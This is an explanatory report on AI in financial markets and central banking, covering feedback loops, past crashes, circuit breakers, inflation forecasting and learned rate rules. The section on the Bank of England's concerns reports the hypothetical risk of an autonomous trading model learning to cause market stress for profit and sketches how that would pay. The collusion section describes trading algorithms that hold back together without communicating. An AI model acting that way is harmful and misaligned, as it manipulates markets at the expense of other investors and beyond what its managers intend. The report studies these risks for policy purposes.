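where L is the limit as a multiple of capital (5), H is the firms' total holdings in billions of dollars (10), and m is the fall in price per billion sold (3%). The multiplier is 1.2, so the falls grow until the firms have sold enough shares to bring it below 1. In a deeper market, where $1 billion of sales lowers the price by only 1%, the multiplier is 0.4 and the total fall is 3.2%.

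The limit that protects each firm from ruin also makes it sell. A careful firm might include the effect of its own sales in its tests. With H equal to 1, it would predict a total fall of about 2.3%. That prediction is correct for one firm selling alone, but no test of that firm's model would reveal the other nine firms.

### August 2007 and May 2010

A loop like this probably occurred in the week of 6 August 2007, when several hedge funds that picked stocks with statistical models suffered sudden losses. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo couldn't see the funds' trades, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which buys stocks that have recently done badly and bets against those that have done well.

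The strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday, then gained 5.92% on Friday. A fund with $4 of long positions and $4 of short positions for each dollar of capital would have lost about 27% over the first three days. Funds that cut their positions on Thursday would have missed most of the recovery.

Khandani and Lo suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, perhaps to cover losses elsewhere, and so moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios. In a follow-up using transaction records, they found signs of a large sell-off from Monday's opening until about 1 pm. They also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell had pulled back starting on Wednesday. The explanation fits the data but remains an inference because the funds' own records are private. The funds had used models to choose their similar portfolios, although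 managers may have ordered many of the sales.

The crash of 6 May 2010 is better documented. Staff of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September. At 2:32 pm, on a day when shares were already falling, an investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to target sales of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

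High-frequency traders, whose programs hold positions only briefly, bought many of the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades raised the volume, so the selling program sped up even though there were few new buyers. The main share indices fell by a further 5% to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had been made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier values.

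Automated trading played a direct part in the 2010 flash crash, but researchers still dispute how much the large order mattered. US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same futures market that day by placing orders he meant to cancel. The 2007 and 2010 episodes both show that automated strategies can amplify one another's effects. Neither is evidence about modern learned models, because the 2007 funds used older statistical methods and the 2010 program followed a fixed rule.

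### Collusion without communication

Models can also interact badly in calm markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), a working paper by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, simulates a market in which a few traders are given an asset's value, others buy and sell at random, and a market maker sets the price. Each informed trader is a Q-learning algorithm, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of how profitable each order size has been in each situation, usually chooses the best and occasionally tries another at random. Its inputs include past prices but not its rivals' orders, and it can't send messages.

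Traders can earn more by colluding. Suppose an asset is worth $10 more than its price, and each unit that two traders buy raises the price by $1. If they buy x and y units, the first earns x(10 − x − y) dollars. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's order, both buy 3.33 units and earn $11.11 each. If they collude and buy only 2.5 units each, they earn $12.50 each, at the expense of the people who trade with them. The price also rises by only $5 instead of $6.67, so it reveals less about the asset's value.

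Either trader could earn more still by cheating. Buying 3.75 units while the other buys 2.5 earns $14.06, a one-off gain of $1.56. But if the other then trades competitively for two rounds, the cheating trader earns $1.39 less in each than if both had kept buying 2.5, and ends up worse off overall.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that their algorithms earned profits above the competitive level in two ways. When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned strategies like the one in the example. Each held back while prices looked normal and traded aggressively after an unusual price, which usually meant a rival had placed a large order.

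With a lot of random trading, the algorithms could learn too little about their rivals from prices for this to work, but profits still stayed high because of a flaw in how the algorithms learned. An algorithm that lost money on a large order through bad luck would lower its estimate of that order and stop using it, so it never discovered that the order was usually profitable. If it made money on an order through good luck, it would keep using that order, and later results would correct the estimate. These uneven corrections left all the algorithms placing cautious orders, much as if they had agreed to hold back. Hiding past prices from the algorithms might therefore prevent the first kind of collusion but not this one.

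At a conference in May 2026, Thierry Foucault, of the business school HEC Paris, described a related experiment in which his group let algorithms set an asset's price. The algorithms typically stopped learning before they reached the most competitive price, he says in the transcript, the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). The researchers could easily describe how the algorithms worked, but found their behaviour hard to predict or explain.

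It is doubtful how far either result applies to real markets. Algorithms of this kind need a very large number of rounds to settle, and the market's rules must stay the same throughout. A million rounds at one per trading day would take about 4,000 years, although fast traders could finish much sooner and firms can train models in simulators. Real traders also face many rivals, who can enter the market and take the extra profit, and firms use different algorithms and retrain them at different times. The experiments show that collusion doesn't require communication or intent, but they don't show that it is happening in real markets.

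### The Bank of England's concerns

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Its main concern about markets, according to *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), is that firms using AI could take increasingly similar positions because they rely on the same few models or datasets, or because their own designs converge. If firms with borrowed money then had to sell together, they could deepen a fall in prices. The committee adds that firms may not consider their collective effect on the market.

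According to the analysis, trading firms and hedge funds mostly built their own models, and no single technique did best across tasks. This makes firms less likely, for now, to depend on one supplier's trading model. But firms that train separate models on the same price history could still end up with the same positions.

The committee's more unusual worry is that an autonomous model might learn that it earns more during market stress and so act to make stress more likely. The example of the ten firms shows why this could be profitable. A model that sold about $670 million of borrowed shares could cause the first 2% fall by itself. The ten firms' limits would then cause the rest of the fall, and the model could buy the shares back for roughly $80 million less than it sold them for.

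This is possible, but the committee did not observe it. The model would need to know or guess the other firms' limits, and it would have few real crises to learn from. Rules against market manipulation already apply, but the committee notes that a model might develop such behaviour without its managers intending it or knowing about it.

### The exchange with Parliament

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to potential serious harm, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee called on them to run stress tests specific to AI.

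The Financial Policy Committee found little sign that firms were using advanced AI in their core trading, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). One reason was that firms thought the risk of relying on unpredictable systems outweighed the gain. The committee expected this to change as the technology improved, perhaps quickly.

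The same meeting covered a recent case of firms selling together. After war broke out in the Middle East, some hedge funds unwound positions that many of them held in British government bonds, and funds cut their borrowing against such bonds by 21%, or £19 billion. Their selling amplified the rise in bond yields, but the market kept working. The case shows that similar positions can be a problem even without AI, and that the outcome depends heavily on whether other investors can absorb the sales.

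In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge that the Bank was waiting. She wrote in the letter, dated 1 April, that the Bank was analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, and working with foreign counterparts to simulate when AI agents might herd, meaning buy or sell together. The simulations might also explore how to design agents' objectives to take account of the public interest.

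This only partly answered the request. Simulating invented traders can show how herding might start, but a stress test of real firms would also show who holds what and who would have to sell. Meg Hillier, the Treasury Committee's chair, replied that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*). She criticised the Treasury more strongly, for not yet using its powers over major technology suppliers. By October the Bank was considering an AI stress test, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

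### Simulated herds

The simulations are now called Project Logos, and the Bank for International Settlements is a partner. Researchers observe how agents based on language models behave as they manage portfolios in an artificial market, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in July. The work was still under way in November, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

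*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a separate study by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, provides the most useful published results. Its agents have money in a simulated fund and decide whether to withdraw it. As in a bank run, an investor may withdraw because the fund's assets are weak or because it expects others to withdraw.

The Q-learning agents all withdrew, causing a run even when the fund's assets were strong. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove" effect, in which one bad experience stops a learner from trying the same thing again. An agent that once stayed in the fund and lost money would keep withdrawing and never learn that staying usually paid. This closely resembles the second kind of collusion in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market, where the same weakness in learning makes traders too cautious.

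Agents based on language models never withdrew when the assets were strong, but their choices varied and were hard to predict when the assets were of middling strength. The stability of a market of AI agents may therefore depend on how they make decisions as well as how many there are. Both types of agent faced a very simple choice, so the study can't show how often either would cause a run in a real market.

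Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, gave a more alarming figure at the Atlanta conference. In his simulation, a market began to move as one when adaptive AI traders made up about 6% of it, or even less. He called the work purely experimental, and the figure presumably depends on how strongly his simulated traders react to one another, so it shouldn't be treated as a threshold for real markets.

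### When models steady a market

Faster traders can also make markets steadier by correcting prices that have moved too far. In *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2014), Jonathan Brogaard, Terrence Hendershott and Ryan Riordan studied trades in 120 US stocks from 2008 and 2009. They found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors, even on the most volatile days. The sample includes the 2008 financial crisis, which makes the result more convincing.

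*Rise of the Machines* (2014), by Alain Chaboud and colleagues, is even more relevant to herding because it measured how similar automated traders were in currency markets. The computers' trades were highly correlated with one another, but prices became more efficient, and the correlation didn't appear to make the market work worse on average. This is good evidence that similar strategies are often harmless, though averages can easily hide rare events such as crashes.

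Diversity would help if firms had it. Suppose five of the ten firms had $250 million of capital instead of $200 million, with the same $1 billion of shares. Those five would stay within their limits and wouldn't need to sell, and the price would fall by 4.4% instead of 14%. Firms don't all need different forecasts to prevent the worst outcome, as long as enough of them have spare capital when prices fall.

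The Financial Policy Committee accepts that AI could provide some of this resilience. Better risk models might keep some firms from borrowing too much, and portfolios tailored to individual investors might make their holdings less alike. But cheap data could also make investors' time horizons more alike. Foucault told the conference that, as new sources of data spread, US analysts' short-term profit forecasts improved while their forecasts for several years ahead got worse. He has not shown that this makes crashes more likely, but investors with a well-founded long-term estimate of a company's value are among those most likely to buy when others have to sell.

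### Circuit breakers

US exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, trading ends for the day. Separate rules pause trading in individual stocks whose prices move too far within a few minutes.

In the ten-firm example, a halt doesn't reduce what the firms hold or change their limits, so they still have to sell when trading resumes. It helps only if it gives buyers time to arrive, so that each sale moves the price less. If m fell from 3% to 1% before the firms began selling, the total fall would be about 3% instead of 14%. A halt could make things worse if traders rushed to sell before it began, which economists call the magnet effect.

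Evidence from the 2010 flash crash suggests that pausing trading can help. The fall was too small to trigger the market-wide breaker, but at 2:45:28 pm a separate mechanism paused trading in the futures contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price stabilised and began to recover soon after trading resumed. Five seconds is hardly enough for a person to understand what is happening, so the pause probably worked mainly by interrupting the trading programs.

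China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, prices reached the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening. The authorities suspended the breaker after four days of use. The two thresholds were so close that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly.

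The American circuit breaker halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the group was partly judging its members' own system, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the halts. The halts gave traders time to think, but on three of the four days the index still closed below the level that had triggered the halt.

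Halting stocks one at a time can cause its own problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 stocks and funds. Many of the 471 were funds that hold a basket of stocks, and traders couldn't easily tell what a fund was worth while some of its stocks weren't trading.

In a June speech, *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of similar guardrails for AI. Computer Weekly reported that the Bank and its partners are considering whether circuit breakers or kill switches should limit or stop trading across the market if faulty models cause a meltdown. An ordinary breaker responds only to prices, so it could do this without anyone knowing which orders came from AI. A switch that stopped only AI agents would let everyone else keep trading, but regulators would first need to identify the agents' orders. It would also remove any agents that were buying,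 which could make the remaining sales move prices further.

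## How well do learned models forecast for central banks?

Central banks use machine learning mainly to check data, estimate current economic conditions and analyse text, while their main forecasts still come from conventional models. In calm periods, learned models have forecast inflation slightly better than simple benchmarks. There is little evidence that they would have predicted the inflation surge of 2021 and 2022, and language models that seem to have predicted it may have been trained on text that described it.

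### What central banks use now

The Irving Fisher Committee, a group of central-bank statisticians hosted by the BIS, surveyed 60 jurisdictions in late 2024. Araujo, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Governance and implementation of artificial intelligence in central banks*, report that 25% of the central banks had several AI applications in production, 12% had none, and the rest were running pilots or a few limited applications. Economic modelling and sentiment analysis made up 32% of the uses the banks listed, searching for or generating information 30%, and data tasks such as finding outliers 22%. The banks expected AI to help more with cyber security, statistics and research than with monetary policy.

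For *Artificial Intelligence in Central Banking* (2026), the SEACEN Centre, which trains central-bank staff, approached 33 institutions in the Asia-Pacific region. Of the 19 that responded, 17 used AI.

| Use | Institutions, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Text analysis | 12 |
| Nowcasting | 11 |
| Inflation forecasting | 9 |
| Improving data quality | 5 |

These counts include pilots and small departmental projects, and institutions that use AI may have been more willing to answer. NDTV's *World's Central Banks Are Wary Of AI, Struggling To Quit The Dollar* describes another survey, in which AI was not a core part of operations at most central banks.

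Data cleaning is the most routine of the four uses. *Integrating Non-traditional Data and AI into Central Banking* (Chapman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Bank of Canada system that looks for anomalies in the figures financial institutions submit. The bank has also automated most of its handling of payments data, which used to arrive on hard drives after a week or two, but staff still verify the data.

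Nowcasting benefits from data that arrive before the official statistics. *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking*, by Araujo, Bruno and colleagues, describes a BIS project that estimates the state of the Swiss economy from retail sales, rail transport and health insurance data. It also describes a language model that Denmark's central bank uses to track the skills employers ask for in job advertisements.

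Central banks mostly use learned models to supplement older forecasting models. Central Banking's *Central banks complement traditional models with AI*, based on a 2026 comparison of 31 central banks, reports that economists still prefer time-series and semi-structural models (the latter combine economic theory with patterns in the data). Most economics departments now use machine learning alongside them.

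### How a random forest forecasts inflation

A random forest is a collection of several hundred decision trees. Economists first arrange past data into monthly records. Each record pairs what they knew that month, such as unemployment, oil prices and recent inflation, with the inflation rate over the following year. An algorithm then builds the forest in four steps.

1. It draws a random sample of the months, allowing repeats.
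2. It picks a few indicators at random and finds the one, and the cutoff value, that best separates months followed by high inflation from months followed by low inflation. It might put the months when oil prices had risen by more than 20% in one branch and the others in a second.
3. It repeats the second step within each branch until every group contains only a handful of months.
4. It builds several hundred more trees in the same way, each from a new sample.

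To forecast, the program finds the current month's group in each tree and averages the inflation that followed the months in that group. If those rates were 3.8%, 4.4% and 5.0%, the tree's forecast is 4.4%. The forest's forecast is the average of all the trees' forecasts, which cancels out many of the errors of single trees.

The forecast is therefore a weighted average of past outcomes:

forecast = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

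Here yᵢ is the inflation that followed month i, and the weight wᵢ is larger the more often month i falls in the same group as the current month. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.

*Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known evidence for this method. It uses 122 monthly US series starting in 1960 to forecast inflation for each month from 1990 to 2015. The benchmarks include a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is, and a model that uses only past inflation. Earlier researchers had found such benchmarks very hard to beat.

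The random forest did best overall, and the learned models reduced the mean squared error by up to 30%. Because the errors are squared, a 30% reduction makes the typical error about 16% smaller. This was a useful gain, but the test period contained no surge like the one that followed the pandemic.

### The surge of 2021 and 2022

A standard random forest's forecast is a weighted average of past values in its training data, so it can't forecast a rate higher than any in that data. Annual inflation in the euro area never exceeded 4.1% between the currency's launch in 1999 and the end of 2020, but it reached 10.6% in October 2022. A forest trained to forecast the inflation rate using only data from 1999 to 2020 could not have predicted a rate above 4.1%.

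US records include the high inflation of the 1970s, so a random forest trained on them could in principle forecast a high rate. But it would forecast one only if conditions in early 2021 resembled those of the 1970s more than those of the calm decades since. Developers can partly avoid the problem by forecasting changes in inflation instead of its level, although the forest then can't forecast a change larger than the largest in the records.

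Central banks' own forecasts also missed the surge. This table compares the forecasts published each December for the following year with a naive rule that inflation will stay at the bank's estimate, made at the time, for the year just ending. The US figures are Federal Reserve policymakers' median forecasts of inflation from one fourth quarter to the next, while the European Central Bank (ECB) figures are staff forecasts of average inflation over the year.

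| Year | Central bank's forecast | Naive rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2021 | 1.8% | 1.2% | About 5.7% |
| US, 2022 | 2.6% | 5.3% | About 5.7% |
| US, 2023 | 3.1% | 5.6% | About 2.8% |
| Euro area, 2021 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Euro area, 2022 | 3.2% | 2.6% | 8.4% |
| Euro area, 2023 | 6.3% | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Over the three years, the Federal Reserve's forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and the naive rule's by 2.6. The ECB's forecasts were off by an average of 2.6 points, and the naive rule's by 3.7. Part of the error for 2022 came from Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which raised energy prices after the forecasts were published. No model could have predicted the invasion from 2021 economic data.

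If a random forest had reduced the Federal Reserve's average error by 16%, as in the earlier study, it would still have missed by about 2 points. In the ECB working paper *Density Forecasts of Inflation* (2023), Michele Lenza and colleagues found that the central forecasts of a related kind of forest moved very closely with the ECB's own. A model that agrees with the ECB most of the time probably offers little protection against the ECB's largest errors.

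Philippe Goulet Coulombe reports a better result in *A Neural Phillips Curve and a Deep Output Gap* (2025). His neural network captured the rise in US inflation in 2021 and attributed it to an economy running above its normal capacity since late 2020. This suggests a different design can pick up signals that conventional models miss. But he first circulated the paper in February 2022, when the rise was already well known, and researchers are more likely to finish and publish a model that fits a recent surprise. Forecasts the network made before the next surprise would be stronger evidence.

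### Why a language model's forecast can be memory

Language models seemed to do better still. Miguel Faria-e-Castro and Fernando Leibovici, of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, used Google's PaLM model to forecast inflation for 2019 to 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (2024), they report that PaLM's errors were lower than those of a survey of professional forecasters in most of those years. They call these forecasts in-sample, because the model's training data may have included the actual inflation figures.

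Economists testing an ordinary model on past data can refit it at each date using only the data available then. Refitting a large language model for every month of a backtest would be far too expensive, so researchers usually add an instruction to the prompt, such as "use only information from before 2021". This does not change the model's parameters or remove anything they encode about later years.

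Lopez-Lira and colleagues, whose study of memorisation also casts doubt on trading backtests, tested whether such instructions work. They asked GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, whether US economic growth in a given quarter would be above 2.5%. Growth exceeded that threshold in about half of past quarters, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Period | Correct answers |
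|---|---|
| Before 2010, with an instruction to ignore everything after 2010 | 97.6% |
| After 2010, with the same instruction | 98.0% |
| After the real end of the training data | 40% |

If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen after 2010. The 40% figure comes from only a few quarters, so it doesn't show that the model is worse than guessing, but it is far below 98%. The model often recalled past data precisely, giving unemployment rates correct to a tenth of a percentage point.

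Lower accuracy after 2010 would not have settled the matter either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has seen the outcomes, nobody can tell from its answers how well it would have forecast without them. A model that forecasts poorly might lack skill, or it might be making the kind of mistake a forecaster of the time would have made. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model's apparent accuracy depends on memorisation. The test can identify unreliable backtests, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues' proof implies that passing it doesn't establish that a backtest is sound.

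Removing names and dates from the input doesn't reliably prevent a model from recognizing it. After researchers masked the names, numbers, places and dates in a transcript from the furniture company Ethan Allen, GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year.

Memory can also be inaccurate in ways that distort a backtest. *Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve working paper (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), tested language models on past economic figures and their release dates. The models were precise about some recent statistics but less accurate about older ones. They also tended to mix first published figures with later revisions, and figures for one period with those for earlier and later periods. If an agency first reported growth of 2% and later revised it to 3%, a model that recalls 2.5% is using information that nobody had when the first figure was published.

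The models often gave individual release dates accurately, but Crane and colleagues found that on any given day a model was likely to treat some unreleased figure as already available. Even if a model had only a 1% chance of being wrong about each of 100 series, and the errors were independent, it would have a 63% chance of being wrong about at least one. So when a researcher asks a model to imitate a forecaster on a past date, it will probably use some figures that had not yet been released.

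Text analysis has the same weakness. A model that classifies a 2007 article about the housing market may call it negative because its training data covered the 2008 financial crisis, while a reader in 2007 might have called it optimistic. An index built from such classifications could appear to have predicted the crisis. Extracting a stated fact, such as a company's name or a number, is much safer because the right answer doesn't depend on later events.

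### Forecasts made before the figures came out

The clearest test of a model is to record its forecasts before the outcome occurs. Alam, Boyle and Sekhposyan (2026) did this with ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in *ChatMacro*, a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco working paper. ChatGPT forecast past inflation about as well as existing benchmarks, but its real-time forecasts were largely inaccurate and out of date. This is strong evidence that good results on past data don't carry over to real use.

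Language models that search the web do better at nowcasting, an easier task than forecasting a year ahead. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 estimate 16 US indicators for November 2025 to March 2026, repeating each estimate hourly until the official release. They compared the estimates mainly with the Bloomberg consensus, the median estimate of a panel of professional economists.

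The researchers gave more weight to indicators that usually move the stock market. They converted each model's departure from the consensus into a predicted market move, and compared this with the actual move around the release:

score = (E_c − E_m) / (E_c + E_m)

E_c and E_m are the sums of squared errors for the consensus and the model. A score of 0 means the model matched the consensus, and higher is better. GPT-5 scored +0.004, which is a tie because its squared errors were only about 0.8% lower than the consensus's. The other three models did somewhat worse than the consensus.

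A tie with professional economists is a good result for a general model, but 87% of the average model's shortfall came from consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index, three measures that are important to central banks. In a second test, the researchers simulated hourly bets on the official figures. The Bloomberg consensus and the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast, a conventional statistical model, beat all four language models on consumer prices. For economic growth, three of the four beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, though none beat the New York Fed's.

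These bets provide less evidence than you would expect from their number, because many of them depended on the same releases. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets on a single growth figure, and a wrong estimate early on could have made it lose hundreds of them. The main test included only about five releases of each monthly indicator.

Zhao and colleagues ran a further test in July and August 2026 with one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Alone, the model scored −0.080, meaning its squared error was about 17% higher than the consensus's. A team of agents built on the same model, in which one researched and another checked, scored +0.020, meaning its squared error was about 4% lower.

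A simple calculation shows why it is hard to improve on a consensus. Suppose the official figure differs from the consensus by s, and a model's estimate differs from it by d. If the model has the direction right with probability p, its expected squared error is

s² + d² − 2sd(2p − 1)

This is lower than the consensus's s² only if d is less than 2s(2p − 1). To beat the consensus, a model whose departures are as large as the actual surprises has to get the direction right more than 75% of the time. Claude alone was right 38% of the time, so on this calculation any departure made its forecast worse. The team was right 54% of the time, which would justify departures of up to 16% of the actual surprise. Its departures averaged 42%, so its positive score must have come from being right on the releases that counted most, or from luck. Two months of data is too little to tell which.

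### Which errors staff can catch

A central bank can tolerate a model's errors if someone is likely to notice them before the rate committee uses the result. When a model flags an entry in a bank's accounts, staff can check it with the bank that sent it. They can also check a random sample of the other entries to estimate how many errors the model missed.

The official figure usually arrives within weeks and corrects any error in a nowcast, but a committee may meet before then. GPT-5's estimate of US consumer-price inflation for March 2026 stayed at about 2.7% until 8 April, then rose to about 3%, close to the official figure published two days later. A committee relying on the earlier estimate on 7 April would have had a figure about 0.3 percentage points too low. Comparing it with conventional nowcasts could have revealed the disagreement, but not which estimate was right.

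Errors in text analysis are harder to notice. Retraining raised the accuracy of the BIS's language models on monetary terminology from 50–60% to about 90%. Suppose a model with that accuracy sorts sentences by whether they point to higher or lower interest rates, and is equally likely to misclassify either kind. If the true share pointing to higher rates rises from 50% to 70%, the model's index rises from 50% to 66%, so economists can still see the change.

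The errors are more harmful when they go in one direction. If the model misses warnings about inflation because people have begun to describe it in new words, the index may stay flat as the warnings multiply. Nobody publishes an official figure for the tone of a thousand speeches, so no later release would expose the mistake. To catch it, staff would have to classify a fresh sample themselves regularly. Similarly, someone who reads only a summary can't know that the model left out a minority view.

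Forecasts a year or more ahead need the most caution, because the committee acts on them before it can see their errors, and evidence about their reliability accumulates slowly. A bank that forecasts inflation over the next 12 months makes 60 forecasts in five years if it forecasts monthly. Consecutive forecasts share 11 of their 12 months, so the record is closer to five independent tests than to 60.

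A learned forecast can also influence the policy debate through the economists' own forecast. Economists may adjust theirs towards the model's, and the two then seem to the committee to confirm each other. Staff can prevent this by recording their forecast before they see the model's. They can also show the committee both forecasts next to a naive one, with the past errors of all three.

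## Could a learned model take a central bank's decisions?

An algorithm can learn an interest-rate rule by trial and error in a simulated economy, and some learned rules do better there than the formulas economists have written. But the results depend heavily on how researchers simulated the economy and how much weight they gave to inflation and output. No central bank is known to let a learned model set its rate, and the Bank for International Settlements has advised against it.

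### Learning a rule by trial and error

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of a central bank that learns a rate rule by reinforcement learning over many simulated economic histories. The state is what the bank observes, such as inflation and the output gap (how far output is above or below its normal level, in per cent). The action is the interest rate. The simulated economy then moves on by a quarter, and the bank incurs a loss, such as

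loss = (π − 2)² + λy²

where π is inflation, 2 is the target, y is the output gap and λ is the weight on output. The algorithm varies the rate a little at random and adjusts its rule towards the choices that led to smaller losses. It adds up the losses over many quarters because a rate change takes time to affect the economy.

Somebody has to choose λ. Suppose that if the bank leaves its rate at 4%, inflation next year will be 4% and output will be normal. Each extra percentage point on the rate lowers inflation by half a point and output by 1%. If the bank raises the rate by x points, its loss is

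(2 − 0.5x)² + λx²

which is smallest when x = 2 / (0.5 + 2λ).

| Weight on output (λ) | Best rate | Inflation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% below normal |
| 1 | 4.8% | 3.6% | 0.8% below normal |

Both choices use the same forecast but differ in how much lost output the bank will accept to reduce inflation. That is a value judgement, so no amount of data can show which choice is right.

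Even "equal weights" is ambiguous. In *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021) give inflation and the output gap the same weight (λ = 1). They point out that equal weights on inflation and unemployment would put only a quarter of that weight on output, because output typically moves about twice as much as unemployment. In the example, that choice alone changes the best rate by 1.2 percentage points.

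### Rules learned in an estimated economy

The best-known study of this kind is by Hinterlang and Tänzer and was published by Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank. They used 80 quarters of US data, from mid-1987 to mid-2007, to estimate how inflation and output respond to interest rates, once with linear equations and once with small neural networks. A learning algorithm then developed rules for setting interest rates in each simulated economy without being given its equations.

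To test the rules, Hinterlang and Tänzer replayed the 20 years with the same shocks and compared the average losses. One benchmark was the rule that the economist John Taylor published in 1993:

rate = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y

Another was a "balanced" version that responds twice as strongly to the output gap.

| Rule | Loss in the linear economy | Loss in the neural-network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual US rates | 1.91 | 1.91 |
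| Taylor's rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
| Balanced rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned rule | 1.80 | 1.04 |

The best learned rule reduced the loss by about 45% in the neural-network economy but by only 6% in the linear one. The balanced rule, which isn't learned, achieved about 70% of the larger reduction.

In the neural-network economy, raising the interest rate when output is below normal raises inflation, the opposite of what most economists expect. This surprised Hinterlang and Tänzer, who suggest that it comes from the 1990s, when output recovered while cheaper computers and other factors held inflation down. The effect is part of the reason Taylor's rule does badly in this economy, so some of the learned rule's advantage may come from exploiting a relationship that doesn't exist outside the simulation.

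The algorithm also learned very different rules in the two economies, even though the data and the loss were the same. This table gives the rates prescribed by each economy's simplest learned rule.

| Rule | Inflation 2%, normal output | Inflation 3%, output 1% below normal |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's rule | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Learned in the linear economy | 6.2% | 8.3% |
| Learned in the neural-network economy | 3.6% | 4.1% |

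A central bank would need to know which model of the economy was more accurate before it could use either rule. The neural networks fit the past data better, but that doesn't show that they predict the effects of a new policy better.

Hinterlang and Tänzer tested their linear rules in 11 other economic models. The simple rule from the neural-network economy did 11% worse than Taylor's on average, while a version that also used the previous quarter's figures did 19% better. They couldn't test their best-scoring rule this way because it isn't linear.

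Later studies have similar limits. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025), a Stanford course project, compared nine learning methods with Taylor's rule in a linear model of the economy fitted to US data from 1955 to 2025. Standard Q-learning did best, scoring about 10% better than Taylor's rule, but scores varied so much between simulated histories that the lead could easily be luck. Never changing the interest rate scored only 5% worse than Taylor's rule. That suggests the model understates the effect of interest rates, since few economists would expect a rate frozen for 20 years to do so well.

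*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Khundadze and Semmler of a simulated euro area with a northern and a southern bloc. Their learned policy stabilised the economy at least as well on average as a conventional optimiser that recalculates its plan every period, and it coped better when a shock hit the two blocs differently. The optimiser is a harder benchmark than a fixed formula, but the economy was still simulated.

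Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training and testing rules in the same estimated economy mostly measures how well each algorithm solves that economy. Even a rule that solves it perfectly could fail in the real economy.

### A simulated committee

*FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) simulates the people who set US interest rates instead of looking for the best rule for setting them. An agent based on the language model GPT-4o represents each of the twelve voting members of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), using that member's real biography, recent speeches and policy leanings. The agents receive the economic figures available before the meeting and discuss the economy, then the rate. The chair proposes a rate and the others vote.

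An earlier version of *FOMC In Silico* (2025) simulated the Federal Reserve's July 2025 meeting. The simulated committee chose a rate of 4.42%, within the range of 4.25% to 4.50% that the real committee kept. The 2026 version covers 218 meetings since 2000. Its average error was 0.083 percentage points, compared with 0.126 for predicting no change. At the 74 meetings where the Federal Reserve changed its rate, the simulation got the direction right 92% of the time.

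*SimFOMC*, an opinion piece from the news site Blockworks, cites this accuracy to argue for an all-AI committee, because a model that can predict what someone will do can supposedly do that person's job. But the test measures how closely the simulation matched the Federal Reserve's decisions, not whether those decisions were best. If the committee raised rates too late in 2022, a perfect imitation would also have raised them too late.

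The simulation also starts each meeting from the rate the central bank actually set at the previous one, so the model's errors never accumulate. If the model set policy, its earlier decisions would affect the conditions at each later meeting.

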